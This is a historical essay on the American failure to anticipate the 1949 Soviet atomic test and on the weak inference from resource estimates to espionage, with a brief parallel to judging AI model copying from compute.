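# The early Soviet atomic test of 1949 as a precedent for inferring espionage from resources

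## How the Soviet bomb surprised Washington and why spying became the explanation

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, RDS-1, on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. American intelligence, which named the explosion Joe-1, had expected it to come years later. Declassified files show that the American estimate at the time gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as a remote possibility (Burr 2009). CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date in a paper of 20 September, three weeks after the test. President Harry Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. Early in 1950 British authorities arrested Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the American bomb during the war and had passed its secrets to Moscow.

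Fuchs's exposure as a spy seemed to explain why the Soviet bomb came almost four years before the predicted date. Soviet agents did steal atomic secrets, but the claim that the theft caused the bomb's early arrival needs separate proof.

Spying was not Washington's first explanation for the Soviet bomb. In his announcement, Truman treated the Soviet success as expected and recalled having said nearly four years earlier that the essential theoretical knowledge was "already widely known" (Truman Library, 1949). Suspicion surfaced in private within weeks. On 17 October 1949, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado asked the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, why the Soviets should "stumble on to the very best way" of doing the job without some outside help. Hillenkoetter answered that Soviet science was highly proficient. Burr remarks that Fuchs's arrest some months later supplied part of the real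 answer.

Direct evidence of the theft came instead from American codebreakers, who were decrypting wartime Soviet intelligence cables in the programme now known as Venona. A memorandum by the codebreaking agency, AFSA (1950), lists Fuchs among the spies who appear in recovered messages of 1944 and dates his identification to August 1949, before anyone in Washington knew of the test. Fuchs's confession led to the courier Harry Gold. According to Time's *Worse Than Murder*, the trail from Gold led to David Greenglass, a machinist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

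By the time the Rosenbergs were sentenced in April 1951, espionage had become the explanation for the bomb's early date. Judge Irving Kaufman used the forecast to measure their crime, telling them they had put the bomb into Russian hands "years before our best scientists predicted" (Teaching American History, *Sentencing of Ethel and Julius Rosenberg*). The Record-Courier's wire report, *Death Penalty handed to atomic spies*, described a man and woman who "stole America's A-bomb secret". Short popular histories still emphasise the spies. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, for example, presents Joe-1 as a near copy of the American plutonium bomb, built from Fuchs's descriptions.

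Officials who had investigated the damage attributed less to spying. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a congressional staff study for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, credited four spies with advancing the Soviet programme by at least 18 months, but acknowledged that the Soviets might have succeeded unaided. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, put Fuchs's contribution at one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report of November 1950. Even two years is only about half the time between the August 1949 test and mid-1953.

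### From ore to weapon

Joe-1 was a plutonium bomb, and making plutonium takes a long series of industrial steps. Miners have to find and dig uranium ore, which a factory turns into very pure uranium metal. The metal fuels a production reactor, which is built to turn uranium into plutonium in quantity. A chemical plant then separates the plutonium from the used fuel. A weapons laboratory can assemble a bomb only after that, although its designers can start work years earlier.

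Ore depends on geology, labour and transport, and no stolen document can supply it. The metal factory, the reactor and the chemical plant also require knowledge, but a builder with every drawing still has to find the steel, instruments, electric power and skilled workers. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, describes how Walter Carpenter, president of the chemical company DuPont, explained this to a government committee in June 1945. DuPont had built the American plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, within 27 months of receiving the basic plans, with help from 10,000 to 15,000 other companies. Carpenter thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build such a plant, even assuming they already had the plans.

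Weapon design is the stage that depends most on knowledge. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy saw some of the worst damage there, because the solutions that Los Alamos had reached at great expense were available to the Soviets early in their own effort. Stolen knowledge can also shorten the industrial stages by helping builders avoid false starts. The United States had built three types of plant to enrich uranium, the alternative to plutonium as bomb material, before one method proved far superior, and Fuchs had worked on that method. But his special knowledge of production concerned enriched uranium rather than plutonium, so his spying alone does not easily explain a plutonium bomb.

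People who had built the American bomb disagreed about which part was hard. According to Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the physicists thought the secret was the physics, while engineers such as General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime project, thought it was the industrial plant and the logistics. The disagreement matters for any claim about time saved, because saving time on a task brings a project's finishing date forward only if that task is on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the date. A finished weapon design is of little use to a laboratory that is still waiting for plutonium. Gordin holds that the uranium shortage and the state of heavy industry most slowed the Soviet builders, who had begun on the physics in the middle of the war.

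### The estimators and what they could not see

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for the national estimate. Its main job was to combine what other agencies had collected, and a Nuclear Energy Group in its Scientific Branch dealt with the Soviet bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005), an article by a CIA historian, describes the analysts as nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the intelligence section of the wartime bomb project. They were competent, but the office was focused on other subjects. None of the roughly 80 estimates that ORE wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with Soviet atomic energy.

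Other agencies shared ORE's error. The Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence branches of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force agreed with the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which went to Truman in July 1948. By the summer of 1949 the regular reports came from the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee, on which all of these bodies, the Navy and the CIA were represented. A State Department note described the committee's report of 1 July 1949 as the first in which reliable intelligence backed up what had been "educated guesses".

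American analysts had to guess because so little information came out of the Soviet Union. ORE's analysts had hoped to follow the programme through scientific papers, but open discussion of atomic energy there had stopped when the Second World War broke out, and after 1945 the Ministry of Internal Affairs ran the weapons sites under increasingly tight security. The Soviets built their nuclear facilities in ten closed cities that did not appear on maps (Bukharin 2004, *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game*). According to Gordin, the United States had no agents on Soviet soil. In 1949 the CIA began training former Soviet citizens to parachute in, but the Soviets caught and shot almost all of them immediately.

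Only indirect evidence remained. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a memoir by the CIA analyst Lowenhaupt, describes intercepted letters from German scientists working in the Soviet Union and a bill of lading for three freight cars of calcium. The calcium was going to Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. Its purity and destination proved that a factory there was making uranium metal in quantity, so the Soviets were at least trying to build a large reactor. Their progress was much less clear. The State Department note mentions a newly completed chemical plant with the "earmarks" of one for extracting plutonium, but warns that the evidence might have been misread. Lowenhaupt concedes that the test showed plutonium production to be "much farther along than we had suspected".

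The analysts could not watch the programme directly, so they tried to work out its progress from industrial capacity, the size of known facilities and, above all, uranium, which they believed they could measure from geology.

### The inference in four steps

In December 1949, before the public had heard of Fuchs, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit complained in a letter to the *New York Times* that the general impression seemed to be "Russia has the bomb, therefore someone must have given her our secrets." Goudsmit, who had studied the failed German bomb project, compared this confidence with that of a German official who in 1943 had felt sure the Americans could spring no surprise. But he also insisted that the Russians had built their bomb without help from Americans or captured Germans, when in fact they had help from both. Houghton quotes the letter at the head of a chapter on how badly Americans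 underrated Soviet science. The letter also shows that a critic can be right that an argument for theft is weak and still be wrong about whether theft occurred.

Goudsmit attacked the resource-based espionage inference, in which someone concludes that a rival stole something because its result came sooner, or was better, than its estimated resources allow. Senator Johnson asked about quality, wondering how the Soviets had hit on the best method, while Judge Kaufman's remark was about timing. The full inference has four steps.

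1. Estimate the inputs. The observer forms an input estimate, a judgement of what the rival has to work with. For the Soviet Union this covered uranium, factories, equipment and experts.
2. Predict a result. A rule turns the inputs into an expected date or quality. ORE's rule drew on the American project's own timetable, and the answer was mid-1953.
3. Observe the result. Joe-1 exploded on 29 August 1949, which left a mismatch, a gap between the predicted result and the observed one, of nearly four years.
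4. Attribute the mismatch to theft.

How much earlier than expected the Soviet test came depends on which prediction is used. It came less than a year before mid-1950, the earliest date analysts had thought possible. Burr wrote in a later account that it came one to four years earlier than expected.

The fourth step tacitly assumes that the forecast gives the date on which the Soviets would have tested a bomb without espionage. If mid-1953 was a poor forecast, part of the mismatch reflects the forecasters' error rather than the effect of espionage.

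### Other explanations for an early bomb

One alternative explanation is that the American estimates used wrong inputs. ORE trusted prewar geological surveys, but by 1946, Steury writes, the Soviets were exploiting usable uranium in the Urals of which Western analysts had no direct evidence. Another input was the starting date. Much of the astonishment in 1949 rested on the belief that the Soviets had begun atomic work only after the war. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* summarises a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the Air Force, whose two researchers relied mostly on openly available Soviet journals and found that the Soviets had begun at about the same time as the Americans.

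A forecast can be wrong even when its inputs are right if the prediction rule is wrong. In September 1945, 300 scientists at Los Alamos signed a memorandum advising against using American experience to predict how fast another country would develop a bomb. The Americans had spent years finding out whether a bomb was feasible at all, and Hiroshima had shown everyone else that it was. Steury also judges that American experience was not a valid guide to the Soviet programme's timeline.

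Gordin stresses greater effort as the explanation. Groves had considered what a ruined economy could manage under normal circumstances. Stalin could drive that economy towards the bomb at the expense of an impoverished population, and could also strip Central and Eastern Europe of industrial plant. An observer can count factories correctly and still misjudge how much of a country's output its ruler will spend on one project.

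The last rival explanation is that the Soviets learned lawfully from published work. In 1945 the American government published a long official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. According to Steury, ORE's timetable made no allowance for such material, espionage, the German scientists, or the advantage of knowing for certain that a bomb could work. ORE knew about the Germans, but its analysts discounted both them and espionage because they thought the shortage of good ore cancelled any benefit. In effect, they assumed that uranium supply would set the pace of the Soviet project.

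None of these explanations excludes theft, and several may each account for part of the gap. ORE maintained until at least July 1950, months after Fuchs's conviction, that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the American project. Espionage could therefore have made the bomb arrive sooner than ORE forecast, but so could everything else on Steury's list.

The question has returned with artificial intelligence. Outsiders again estimate a rival's inputs, chiefly compute (the computing power used to train or run a model), and some take a result that looks too good for those inputs as a sign of copying. The rival might have copied a model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, or its behaviour, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

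### Timeline, 1942 to 1951

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | The first nuclear reactor starts up in Chicago | Gordin |
| August 1944 | Fuchs moves to Los Alamos, where he works until June 1946 | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy |
| July–August 1945 | The United States tests an atomic bomb, then bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Gordin |
| 1945 | Stalin decides to push for a Soviet bomb | Steury |
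| October 1946 | ORE issues its first estimate, a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 | Steury |
| July 1948 | The CIA names mid-1953 as the most probable date | Burr |
| August 1949 | American and British investigators identify Fuchs as a spy | AFSA |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests Joe-1 | Burr |
| 23 September 1949 | Truman announces the explosion | Truman Library |
| Early 1950 | British authorities arrest Fuchs, and a court convicts him | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy |
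| May–June 1950 | American authorities arrest Gold and then Greenglass | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy |
| Late 1950 | The CIA dissolves ORE | Steury |
| 5 April 1951 | Judge Kaufman sentences the Rosenbergs to death | Record-Courier |
| September 1951 | The Soviet Union tests its second atomic bomb | Gordin |

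## Estimating the Soviet uranium supply

Uranium was the one part of the Soviet project that American analysts thought they could quantify. Every route to a bomb requires it. Because the deposits existed before the programme began, a geologist in Washington could estimate them from prewar surveys without seeing any secret factories.

Bukharin lists uranium availability first among the questions that American atomic intelligence pursued. Soviet officials tried to hide the answer by calling natural uranium by names such as lead, tar, phosphorus and bismuth in their documents of the late 1940s and early 1950s. The names varied between facilities and changed from time to time.

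### Known ore and rich ore

Uranium seemed both indispensable and scarce. Before the war it was used mainly in a yellow pigment, so few people had prospected for it and most thought it was rare. Groves set out to secure the available supply through the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body. According to Gordin, the Trust came to control 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. The arrangement was highly secret, and most outside forecasters were unaware of how little known ore remained for anyone else.

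The Western ore was also much richer. Steury defines high-grade ore as at least half uranium and writes that the United States had a near-monopoly of it, while the Soviets often had to work with ore that was 1 to 2 percent uranium. Ignoring losses, a mill needs two tons of 50 percent ore to produce a ton of uranium, compared with 50 to 100 tons of the poorer ore.

Export controls added to American confidence. From April 1946 they covered any equipment that might conceivably be used to produce uranium. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt recalls that a ban on vacuum pumps that month stopped an order from Amtorg, the Soviet trading organisation in New York. By March 1948 the CIA's analysts assumed that the controls were working and that a shortage of laboratory equipment was holding back Soviet atomic plants. Lowenhaupt later questioned how far the controls had slowed the programme,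 if at all, though he thought they had certainly pushed Soviet industry to make a wider range of goods for itself.

The 97 percent figure covers only known deposits, so it reflects who had searched for uranium and who had bought it. That makes it a poor guide to how much a government might find if it started looking. When several governments searched after the war, uranium turned out to be reasonably plentiful.

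### The estimates of 1947 to 1949

In a summary report of 1 June 1947, the analysts estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. The oxide is about 85 percent uranium by weight, so the estimated total was roughly 2,600 tons of uranium.

In the summer of 1948, after more talks with geological consultants, more reading and some new information from the field, the CIA told the president that Soviet reserves were higher than it had supposed. Six months later it reported that it did not have enough information to revise its earlier estimates, although it now thought the Soviets could enlarge a stockpile of bombs faster than it had previously believed.

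The fullest surviving figures come from a State Department note on the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1 July 1949). The committee estimated that the Soviet Union had accumulated 1,325 to 2,150 tons of uranium oxide, with the lower figure the most probable. It estimated annual output at 570 to 850 tons, of which 470 to 700 tons came from outside the Soviet Union. Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, supplied 250 to 400 tons, Czechoslovakia supplied 200 to 250, and Poland and Bulgaria supplied small quantities.

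Subtracting the foreign supply from the total leaves 100 to 150 tons a year from the Soviet Union itself, which covered about a sixth of the world's land. The committee also expected the foreign supply to run out, with the Saxon deposits exhausted in about a year and the Czechoslovak mines between 1955 and 1957. By then the Soviets would have obtained about 2,500 tons of uranium metal, slightly less than the total the analysts had worked with two years earlier.

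Estimates of the Soviet uranium supply depended mainly on how well the Soviets could use low-grade ore, and analysts had almost no information about this. On 24 August 1949, five days before the test, the CIA reported that the Soviets were developing "various means" of exploiting such ore, on a scale it could not estimate. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained after the test that the figures for domestic supply had rested entirely on geological reasoning.

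### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The strongest evidence against the geological figure came from a chemical plant. Making uranium metal requires stripping the oxygen or fluorine from a uranium compound, which metallic calcium can do. In December 1946, a chemical engineer came forward in Berlin and reported that a former I. G. Farben plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had just begun making 500 kilograms of calcium a day for the Soviet Union. He thought the calcium was used to slow down a nuclear process. The Americans knew it was for making uranium metal, because a German company had used calcium that way for the German bomb project, and its specialists were now working for the Soviets.

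By mid-January 1947 further reports had confirmed the story and added that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, so pure that the Bitterfeld plant would have to distil it. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues then looked for a non-nuclear use. During the war the plant had made about 5 tons a month of ordinary calcium for radio tubes, along with some 20 tons of calcium alloys for railway bearings. American industry outside the atomic programme used between 3 and 5 tons of calcium a year. British intelligence made its own survey of ordinary uses as a check. No ordinary industry needed 30 tons of distilled calcium a month.

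The purity of the calcium supported the same conclusion. Traces of some elements, especially boron, absorb neutrons and so stop a chain reaction, and any boron in the calcium could end up in the uranium. Frank Spedding, who directed research on uranium metal at Ames, Iowa, supplied the American limits for such impurities. In late 1947 he analysed a calcium sample from Bitterfeld and found it adequate for atomic use. Meanwhile, a British agent at the plant was sending out monthly shipping figures, box by box. Lowenhaupt judged that by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the operation as the Soviets did.

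Two atoms of calcium release one atom of uranium from uranium tetrafluoride, so 30 tons of calcium could in theory yield about 89 tons of uranium metal. A working plant uses more calcium than the minimum and loses some of the product. In his earlier memoir, Lowenhaupt gave the practical yield as 60 tons of metal a month, or 720 tons a year.

That rate looked unsustainable given the June 1947 estimate. A factory working at 60 tons a month would have used up the oxide in hand in about seven months and emptied the reserves by early 1951. The analysts wrote that the calcium appeared to indicate two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, and that a project of this size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves". They kept their estimate of the reserves, discounted the evidence for the reactors, and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly and had made too little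 metal for anything beyond a very small pilot reactor.

This choice followed a sensible rule that the scarcest input in a chain of production sets the output. An Army engineer headed Lowenhaupt's section, and its scientists gradually learned to look for the bottlenecks that an engineering estimate needs. If calcium allows 720 tons a year and ore allows less, ore limits output. But the rule works only if both figures are upper limits. The calcium figure was one, because a plant cannot use more calcium than it receives. The geological figure was closer to a lower limit, since it covered only deposits that had already been found. The calcium order was also evidence about ore, because the Soviet officials who commissioned a large distillation plant presumably expected to have uranium to use the calcium on, and they knew far more about their mines than anyone in Washington did.

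The analysts had some reason for caution. British intelligence had traced ore shipments from Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia to the metal factory at Elektrostal, but these amounted to one ten-ton freight car every ten days. Even if the cars had carried pure oxide, they would have supplied only about 25 tons of metal a month. A factory's capacity is also a guide to planned production and can far exceed current output.

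Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom came from science, were unused to the "softer" information that covert sources provide. This explanation fits Bitterfeld poorly, because the agent's reports consisted of tonnages, specifications and consignment numbers, and an American laboratory had tested the product. Lowenhaupt calls the mistake "hubris". He writes that it never occurred to him and his colleagues that the Soviets might be planning with full engineering information, or that the American ore estimate might be too low.

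The specifications also contained a clue to timing. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld impurity limits worked out from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt's section thought Soviet physicists had learned from a partial mock-up of a reactor. The first Soviet research reactor had actually started up in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946, and Lowenhaupt later concluded that this was why the limits had changed. He admits that the section's guesses were running six months late.

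Intelligence officers trusted the calcium evidence enough to base a sabotage plan on it. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh, who led the British atomic intelligence section, and Charles Campbell, one of Lowenhaupt's American colleagues, planned to poison the calcium with boron. The American atomic authorities lent material enriched in boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons, so that an amount small enough to escape notice would ruin the uranium. Distillation at Bitterfeld then stopped for a year, and the plan now required putting a larger dose into undistilled calcium. The agent refused for fear of discovery, and the Soviet test ended the operation.

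By mid-1949, the uranium estimates based on calcium and on ore differed by hundreds of tons. The Soviets had accumulated 680 tons of distilled calcium, which Lowenhaupt estimated was enough to produce 1,500 tons of uranium metal. From the ore, analysts estimated a probable 850 tons and a possible 1,320. They again based their estimate of the programme on the ore figures. They thought the evidence naturally suggested a long-range plan for two large graphite reactors, but they assumed only one, with a reactor of another type as an alternative.

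This estimate was too high for the first reactor, which the CIA learned in 1956 had a power of 100 megawatts, not the 250 that the analysts had assumed. But it was much too low for the longer run, because by the mid-1950s the Soviets had perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts in operation. Lowenhaupt later thought the Bitterfeld plans should have warned him, because the designs for a Soviet plant to make calcium chloride, the raw material for calcium metal, allowed for doubling its capacity.

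### Did ore limit the first bomb?

A shortage of uranium ore limits the size of a stockpile long before it prevents a first bomb. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The 1949 estimate assumed that each ton of uranium would yield between 200 and 400 grams of plutonium in a reactor, so 15 to 30 tons could supply enough for one bomb. But a reactor needs a full load of uranium to sustain a chain reaction, and the analysts allowed 200 tons for reactors of the Hanford type.

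A first bomb required only enough uranium for the first load of reactor fuel, and by American estimates the Soviets already had it. The analysts thought the Soviets held 514 tons of uranium oxide in June 1947, which would contain about 436 tons of uranium, more than twice the amount needed for that load. At that date the analysts thought the Soviets were short of uranium metal, but that was a shortage of factory capacity, not ore. Even if every number in the ore estimate was right, it did not support predicting a late first test.

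The uranium total did matter in the forecast of later weapons. According to the State Department note, the committee based its estimate of the 1957 bomb stockpile on the 2,500 tons of metal. It also assumed that the Soviets would leave fuel in their reactors longer than the Americans had, and so obtain twice as much plutonium from each ton. If they did not take that extra risk, the maximum stockpile would fall by as much as half. At 200 to 400 grams of plutonium a ton, 2,500 tons of uranium would yield 500 to 1,000 kilograms, enough for roughly 80 to 160 bombs of the Nagasaki type.

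The estimated date of the first Soviet bomb depended on the moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a natural-uranium reactor so that they are more likely to split uranium atoms. The practical choices were very pure graphite and heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces ordinary hydrogen. By July 1949 the Americans had what the note called "definite proof" of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. The committee calculated that if the Soviets relied on heavy-water reactors alone, their stock of heavy water would be the "absolutely limiting factor" and they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951.

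The note reports that not even low-grade rumours had reached Washington that the Soviets were making reactor-grade graphite or buying it abroad. It adds that a graphite reactor "cannot however be dismissed". The committee kept mid-1950 as the earliest possible date because there were signs that a plant for extracting plutonium was already complete.

The heavy-water programme was real, but the plutonium for Joe-1 came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, told Stalin in 1946 that his team had chosen graphite because it was quicker. The CIA did not know of this decision. Its analysts had followed the heavy-water route, which they could see, and they had no agents in the country, so they could not treat a lack of reports about graphite as evidence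 that the Soviets were not using it.

Analysts could have used the evidence from Bitterfeld to correct this mistake too. A heavy-water reactor tolerates more impurities in its uranium than a graphite reactor does, and the Soviets had specified calcium pure enough for graphite. Lowenhaupt found it odd that nobody concluded the Soviets were planning to use graphite. He thought this was because the United States had learned to make very pure uranium and used it in both types of reactor, so the analysts assumed the Soviets might do the same. That was possible, but it didn't explain why a builder planning only heavy-water reactors would pay for the extra purity.

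Some forecasters did base their dates on the uranium supply. The British Joint Intelligence Committee predicted in July 1948 that the Soviets would have a bomb by January 1951, and Steury writes that it relied mainly on the limited supply of uranium. He also thinks that the CIA's most probable date slipped to 1953 because its analysts believed the Soviets could get little uranium from overseas. Uranium therefore probably influenced the Americans' most probable date, but it did not determine their earliest one.

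### What the Soviets had

Russian archives have since provided figures for the actual supply. According to Mellor's *Soviet uranium boosters* (2021), prospectors found a radium mine in Central Asia at the end of the nineteenth century, well before the bomb project. Ichikawa's *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (2021) uses published Russian documents to trace the search from there. Geologists found the first sizeable uranium deposit in 1926 at Taboshar in Tajikistan, where the early miners dug with shovels and carried the ore away by donkey and camel.

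Soviet ore contained far less uranium than the 1 to 2 percent that Steury gives. In 1946 ore from Central Asia averaged 0.07 percent uranium, and ore from two Ukrainian mines averaged 0.05 percent. Combine No. 6, the mining enterprise the government set up in Central Asia, dug 18,000 tons of ore that year and recovered 7 tons of uranium, or more than 2,500 tons of ore for each ton of metal. Saxony and Jáchymov were attractive because their ore was about twice as rich, at 0.15 and 0.14 percent.

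The Soviet government put people to work on these deposits, although a Western geologist who knew the percentages might reasonably have dismissed them. Low-grade ore makes uranium more expensive, but cost did little to restrain Stalin. Combine No. 6, which camp prisoners helped to build, had 9,897 employees in April 1947, nearly a quarter of the atomic administration's workforce, and 21,120 by October 1949. The combine's budget rose from 196 million roubles in 1946 to 249 million in 1947. The government also sent out 245 parties to prospect for uranium.

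The Soviets did not know of great reserves at first. In January 1947 they estimated that deposits inside the country held about 1,400 tons. An early Soviet count of reserves in Eastern Europe gave 1,600 tons for East Germany, 465 for Czechoslovakia, 90 for Bulgaria and 45 for Poland. These figures total 3,600 tons, compared with about 2,600 in the American estimate of June 1947. If the CIA had read the Soviet files, it would have raised its estimate by less than half. The larger error was to treat the total as fixed while thousands of people were finding more uranium.

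| Quantity | American estimate | Russian records, according to Ichikawa |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves, 1947 | 2,200 tons of uranium available to the Soviets | About 1,400 tons inside the Soviet Union alone |
| Saxony | Exhausted in about a year from July 1949 | One deposit, Niederschlema-Alberoda, of over 20,000 tons |
| Czechoslovakia | 200 to 250 tons of oxide a year in 1949 | 84.1 tons of uranium in 1949 |
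| Total annual output | 570 to 850 tons of oxide in July 1949 | 2,080.7 tons in 1950 |

Ichikawa describes the 2,080.7 tons as ore, but the figure must refer to the uranium in the ore, because that much Soviet ore would have held little more than a ton of metal. If the figure includes the foreign mines, it is still more than twice the highest rate the Americans had allowed for a year earlier, and if it excludes them, the gap is wider. The Czechoslovak figure suggests that the Americans overestimated that source, but the totals given with it leave hardly anything for 1947 and 1948, which is difficult to believe. Steury says the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals by 1946, whereas the mines in Ichikawa's account of the 1940s are in Central Asia, Ukraine and the north Caucasus.

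For the first bomb, the quantities were much smaller and the supply was tight. The project needed 200 tons of uranium metal in 1946 and 1947, including 150 tons for its first two reactors, the research reactor in Moscow and the production reactor in the Urals. In 1946 the Soviets obtained 100.8 tons of uranium, 62 of them from abroad. (Ichikawa also quotes 471 tons for 1945, which is hard to reconcile with the much lower total for 1946.) At the rate the Bitterfeld calcium allowed, the 1946 supply would have lasted less than two months. The geological estimate therefore gave a fair idea of the small initial supply, while the calcium order better indicated how much uranium the Soviets planned to obtain.

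The Soviets made up part of the shortfall with captured material. Their physicists found about 100 tons of crude uranium oxide in defeated Germany and shipped it home. The Germans had obtained the ore through occupied Belgium from the Belgian Congo, the same source that the Combined Development Trust later held for the West. If the oxide was of ordinary purity, it contained about 85 tons of uranium, more than half of what the first two Soviet reactors required. The Elektrostal factory made its first kilogram of high-grade uranium metal from this stock in 1945. Until the end of 1946, Soviet mines could supply less than half of the uranium for the Moscow reactor. They could not reliably supply the production reactor and the other plants until 1949, after the finds in Ukraine and the north Caucasus.

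The Soviets got this uranium by prospecting, forced labour, occupation and capture, but foreign secrets may have affected when mining began. The State Defence Committee, the Soviet wartime leadership, ordered the mining of uranium on 27 November 1942. Ichikawa links this change of policy to the leadership's discovery that Germany, Britain and the United States had atomic projects.

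## Judging Soviet industry and scientists

Factories and skilled people were even harder to judge than ore. According to Gordin, anyone forecasting a Soviet bomb had to decide how hard it was to make one and how capable the Soviets were, and even well-informed Americans disagreed about both. Groves thought industry was the hard part, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Many physicists who had worked under him had met leading Soviet physicists between the wars and considered them as able as the scientists at Los Alamos.

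### The forecasts

Groves gave separate estimates for Soviet science and industry when he spoke at the War Department on 28 September 1945. He thought the Soviets would need three years to acquire the scientific knowledge, if their administration was efficient and they had German scientists to help. The industrial problems would take five years with a major effort, or seven to ten at a normal peacetime pace. His wording does not make clear whether the scientific and industrial work would overlap. If it did, a major effort starting at once would, by his estimate, have produced a bomb in autumn 1950, only a year after the actual test. If the industrial work had to wait for the science, the date would have been 1953.

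In October Groves told Congress that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how "all-out" its effort was and how far it neglected security. In November he said that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. He assumed that secrecy would slow the work, but the Soviets built their plants in closed cities and still tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima.

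The physicist Leo Szilard told the House committee in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years to build a bomb. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, also physicists, estimated five years in their 1946 essay "How Close Is the Danger?". They considered several countries, including France, China and Sweden, and asked what incentive each had to build a bomb, how good its scientists and technology were, how much progress it had already made and whether it could obtain uranium.

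The table gives the main forecasts that Gordin collected, with the year each one implied.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Year implied | Reason or condition | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 3 years for science; 5 for industry, or 7 to 10 at a peacetime pace | 1950 to 1955, if the work overlapped | Industry takes longer than science | Every part of the project |
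| Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950 to 1965 | Depends on effort and secrecy | Every part of the project |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 1960 to 1965 | Complete secrecy | Every part of the project |
| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 | Not quoted; physicists generally respected their Soviet colleagues | Wartime project physicist |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 | Not quoted | Limited |
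| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 | Incentive, talent, technology, starting point, uranium | Wartime project physicists |
| Robert Oppenheimer | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | None | Not quoted | Head of Los Alamos |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | At least 4 years, possibly after 1970 | 1952 or later | Not quoted | Head of the Chicago laboratory |
| William Laurence, journalist | November 1948 | About 4 years | 1952 | Not quoted | Some inside access as a reporter |

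Gordin finds that people with more secret information tended to predict later dates, and that the less informed were closer to the truth. One reason is that the secrets concerned the American project. Groves knew how much labour and equipment it had consumed and that the West controlled nearly all the known uranium, but neither fact showed how far the Soviets had got. The one secret that pointed to an earlier date was Soviet espionage, which no forecaster explicitly took into account. Gordin writes that Groves knew more about it than any of the others but seems not to have considered it.

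The pattern is loose and rests on a handful of people. Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was hardly an outsider, yet he and Seitz chose 1951. Laurence knew much less than Compton but chose the same year as Compton's lower figure. Management experience may explain the late dates just as well as secret knowledge does, because Groves, Oppenheimer and Compton had all run large organisations and seen how many things could delay them.

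The forecasters were also vague about what they were predicting. In April 1946 Vandenberg changed his guess from two years to five, but this time he was estimating how long the atomic "secret" would last, not the date of a test. Others could have meant a working reactor, a first explosion or a usable stockpile. Gordin argues that this vagueness let people repeat "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949 without noticing that the predicted date kept getting later.

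The size of the mismatch depends on whose forecast one uses. By Groves's November testimony, the Soviet bomb came at least 11 years early, while Szilard, Bethe and Seitz were wrong by about two years. Judge Kaufman overlooked how close some of those scientists had come when he told the Rosenbergs that the bomb had arrived years before the best American scientists predicted.

### What the industrialists assumed

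Groves based his view of Soviet industry partly on what American companies told him. Houghton (2014) describes in *(W)Archives* how Groves telephoned G. W. Read, a senior official at DuPont, on 21 May 1945. DuPont had built an ammonia plant in Moscow, and Read remembered workers so unskilled that they let the machinery "pound itself to death". He told Groves that even with exact blueprints, the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like Hanford.

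On 1 June Groves heard similar views at a meeting of the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to advise on postwar atomic policy. Four executives from companies in the bomb project spoke about Soviet industry. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, lists Oppenheimer and Compton among the committee's scientific advisers.

According to the minutes that Houghton cites, the executives made different assumptions about outside help:

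- Walter Carpenter of DuPont, who gave the Soviets at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant, assumed that they already had the basic plans. He expected skilled labour, technicians and production facilities to be their main difficulties.
- George Bucher of Westinghouse assumed German help. With captured scientists and technicians, the Soviets might have a pilot plant for electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to enrich uranium, in nine months. Full operation would take at least three years.
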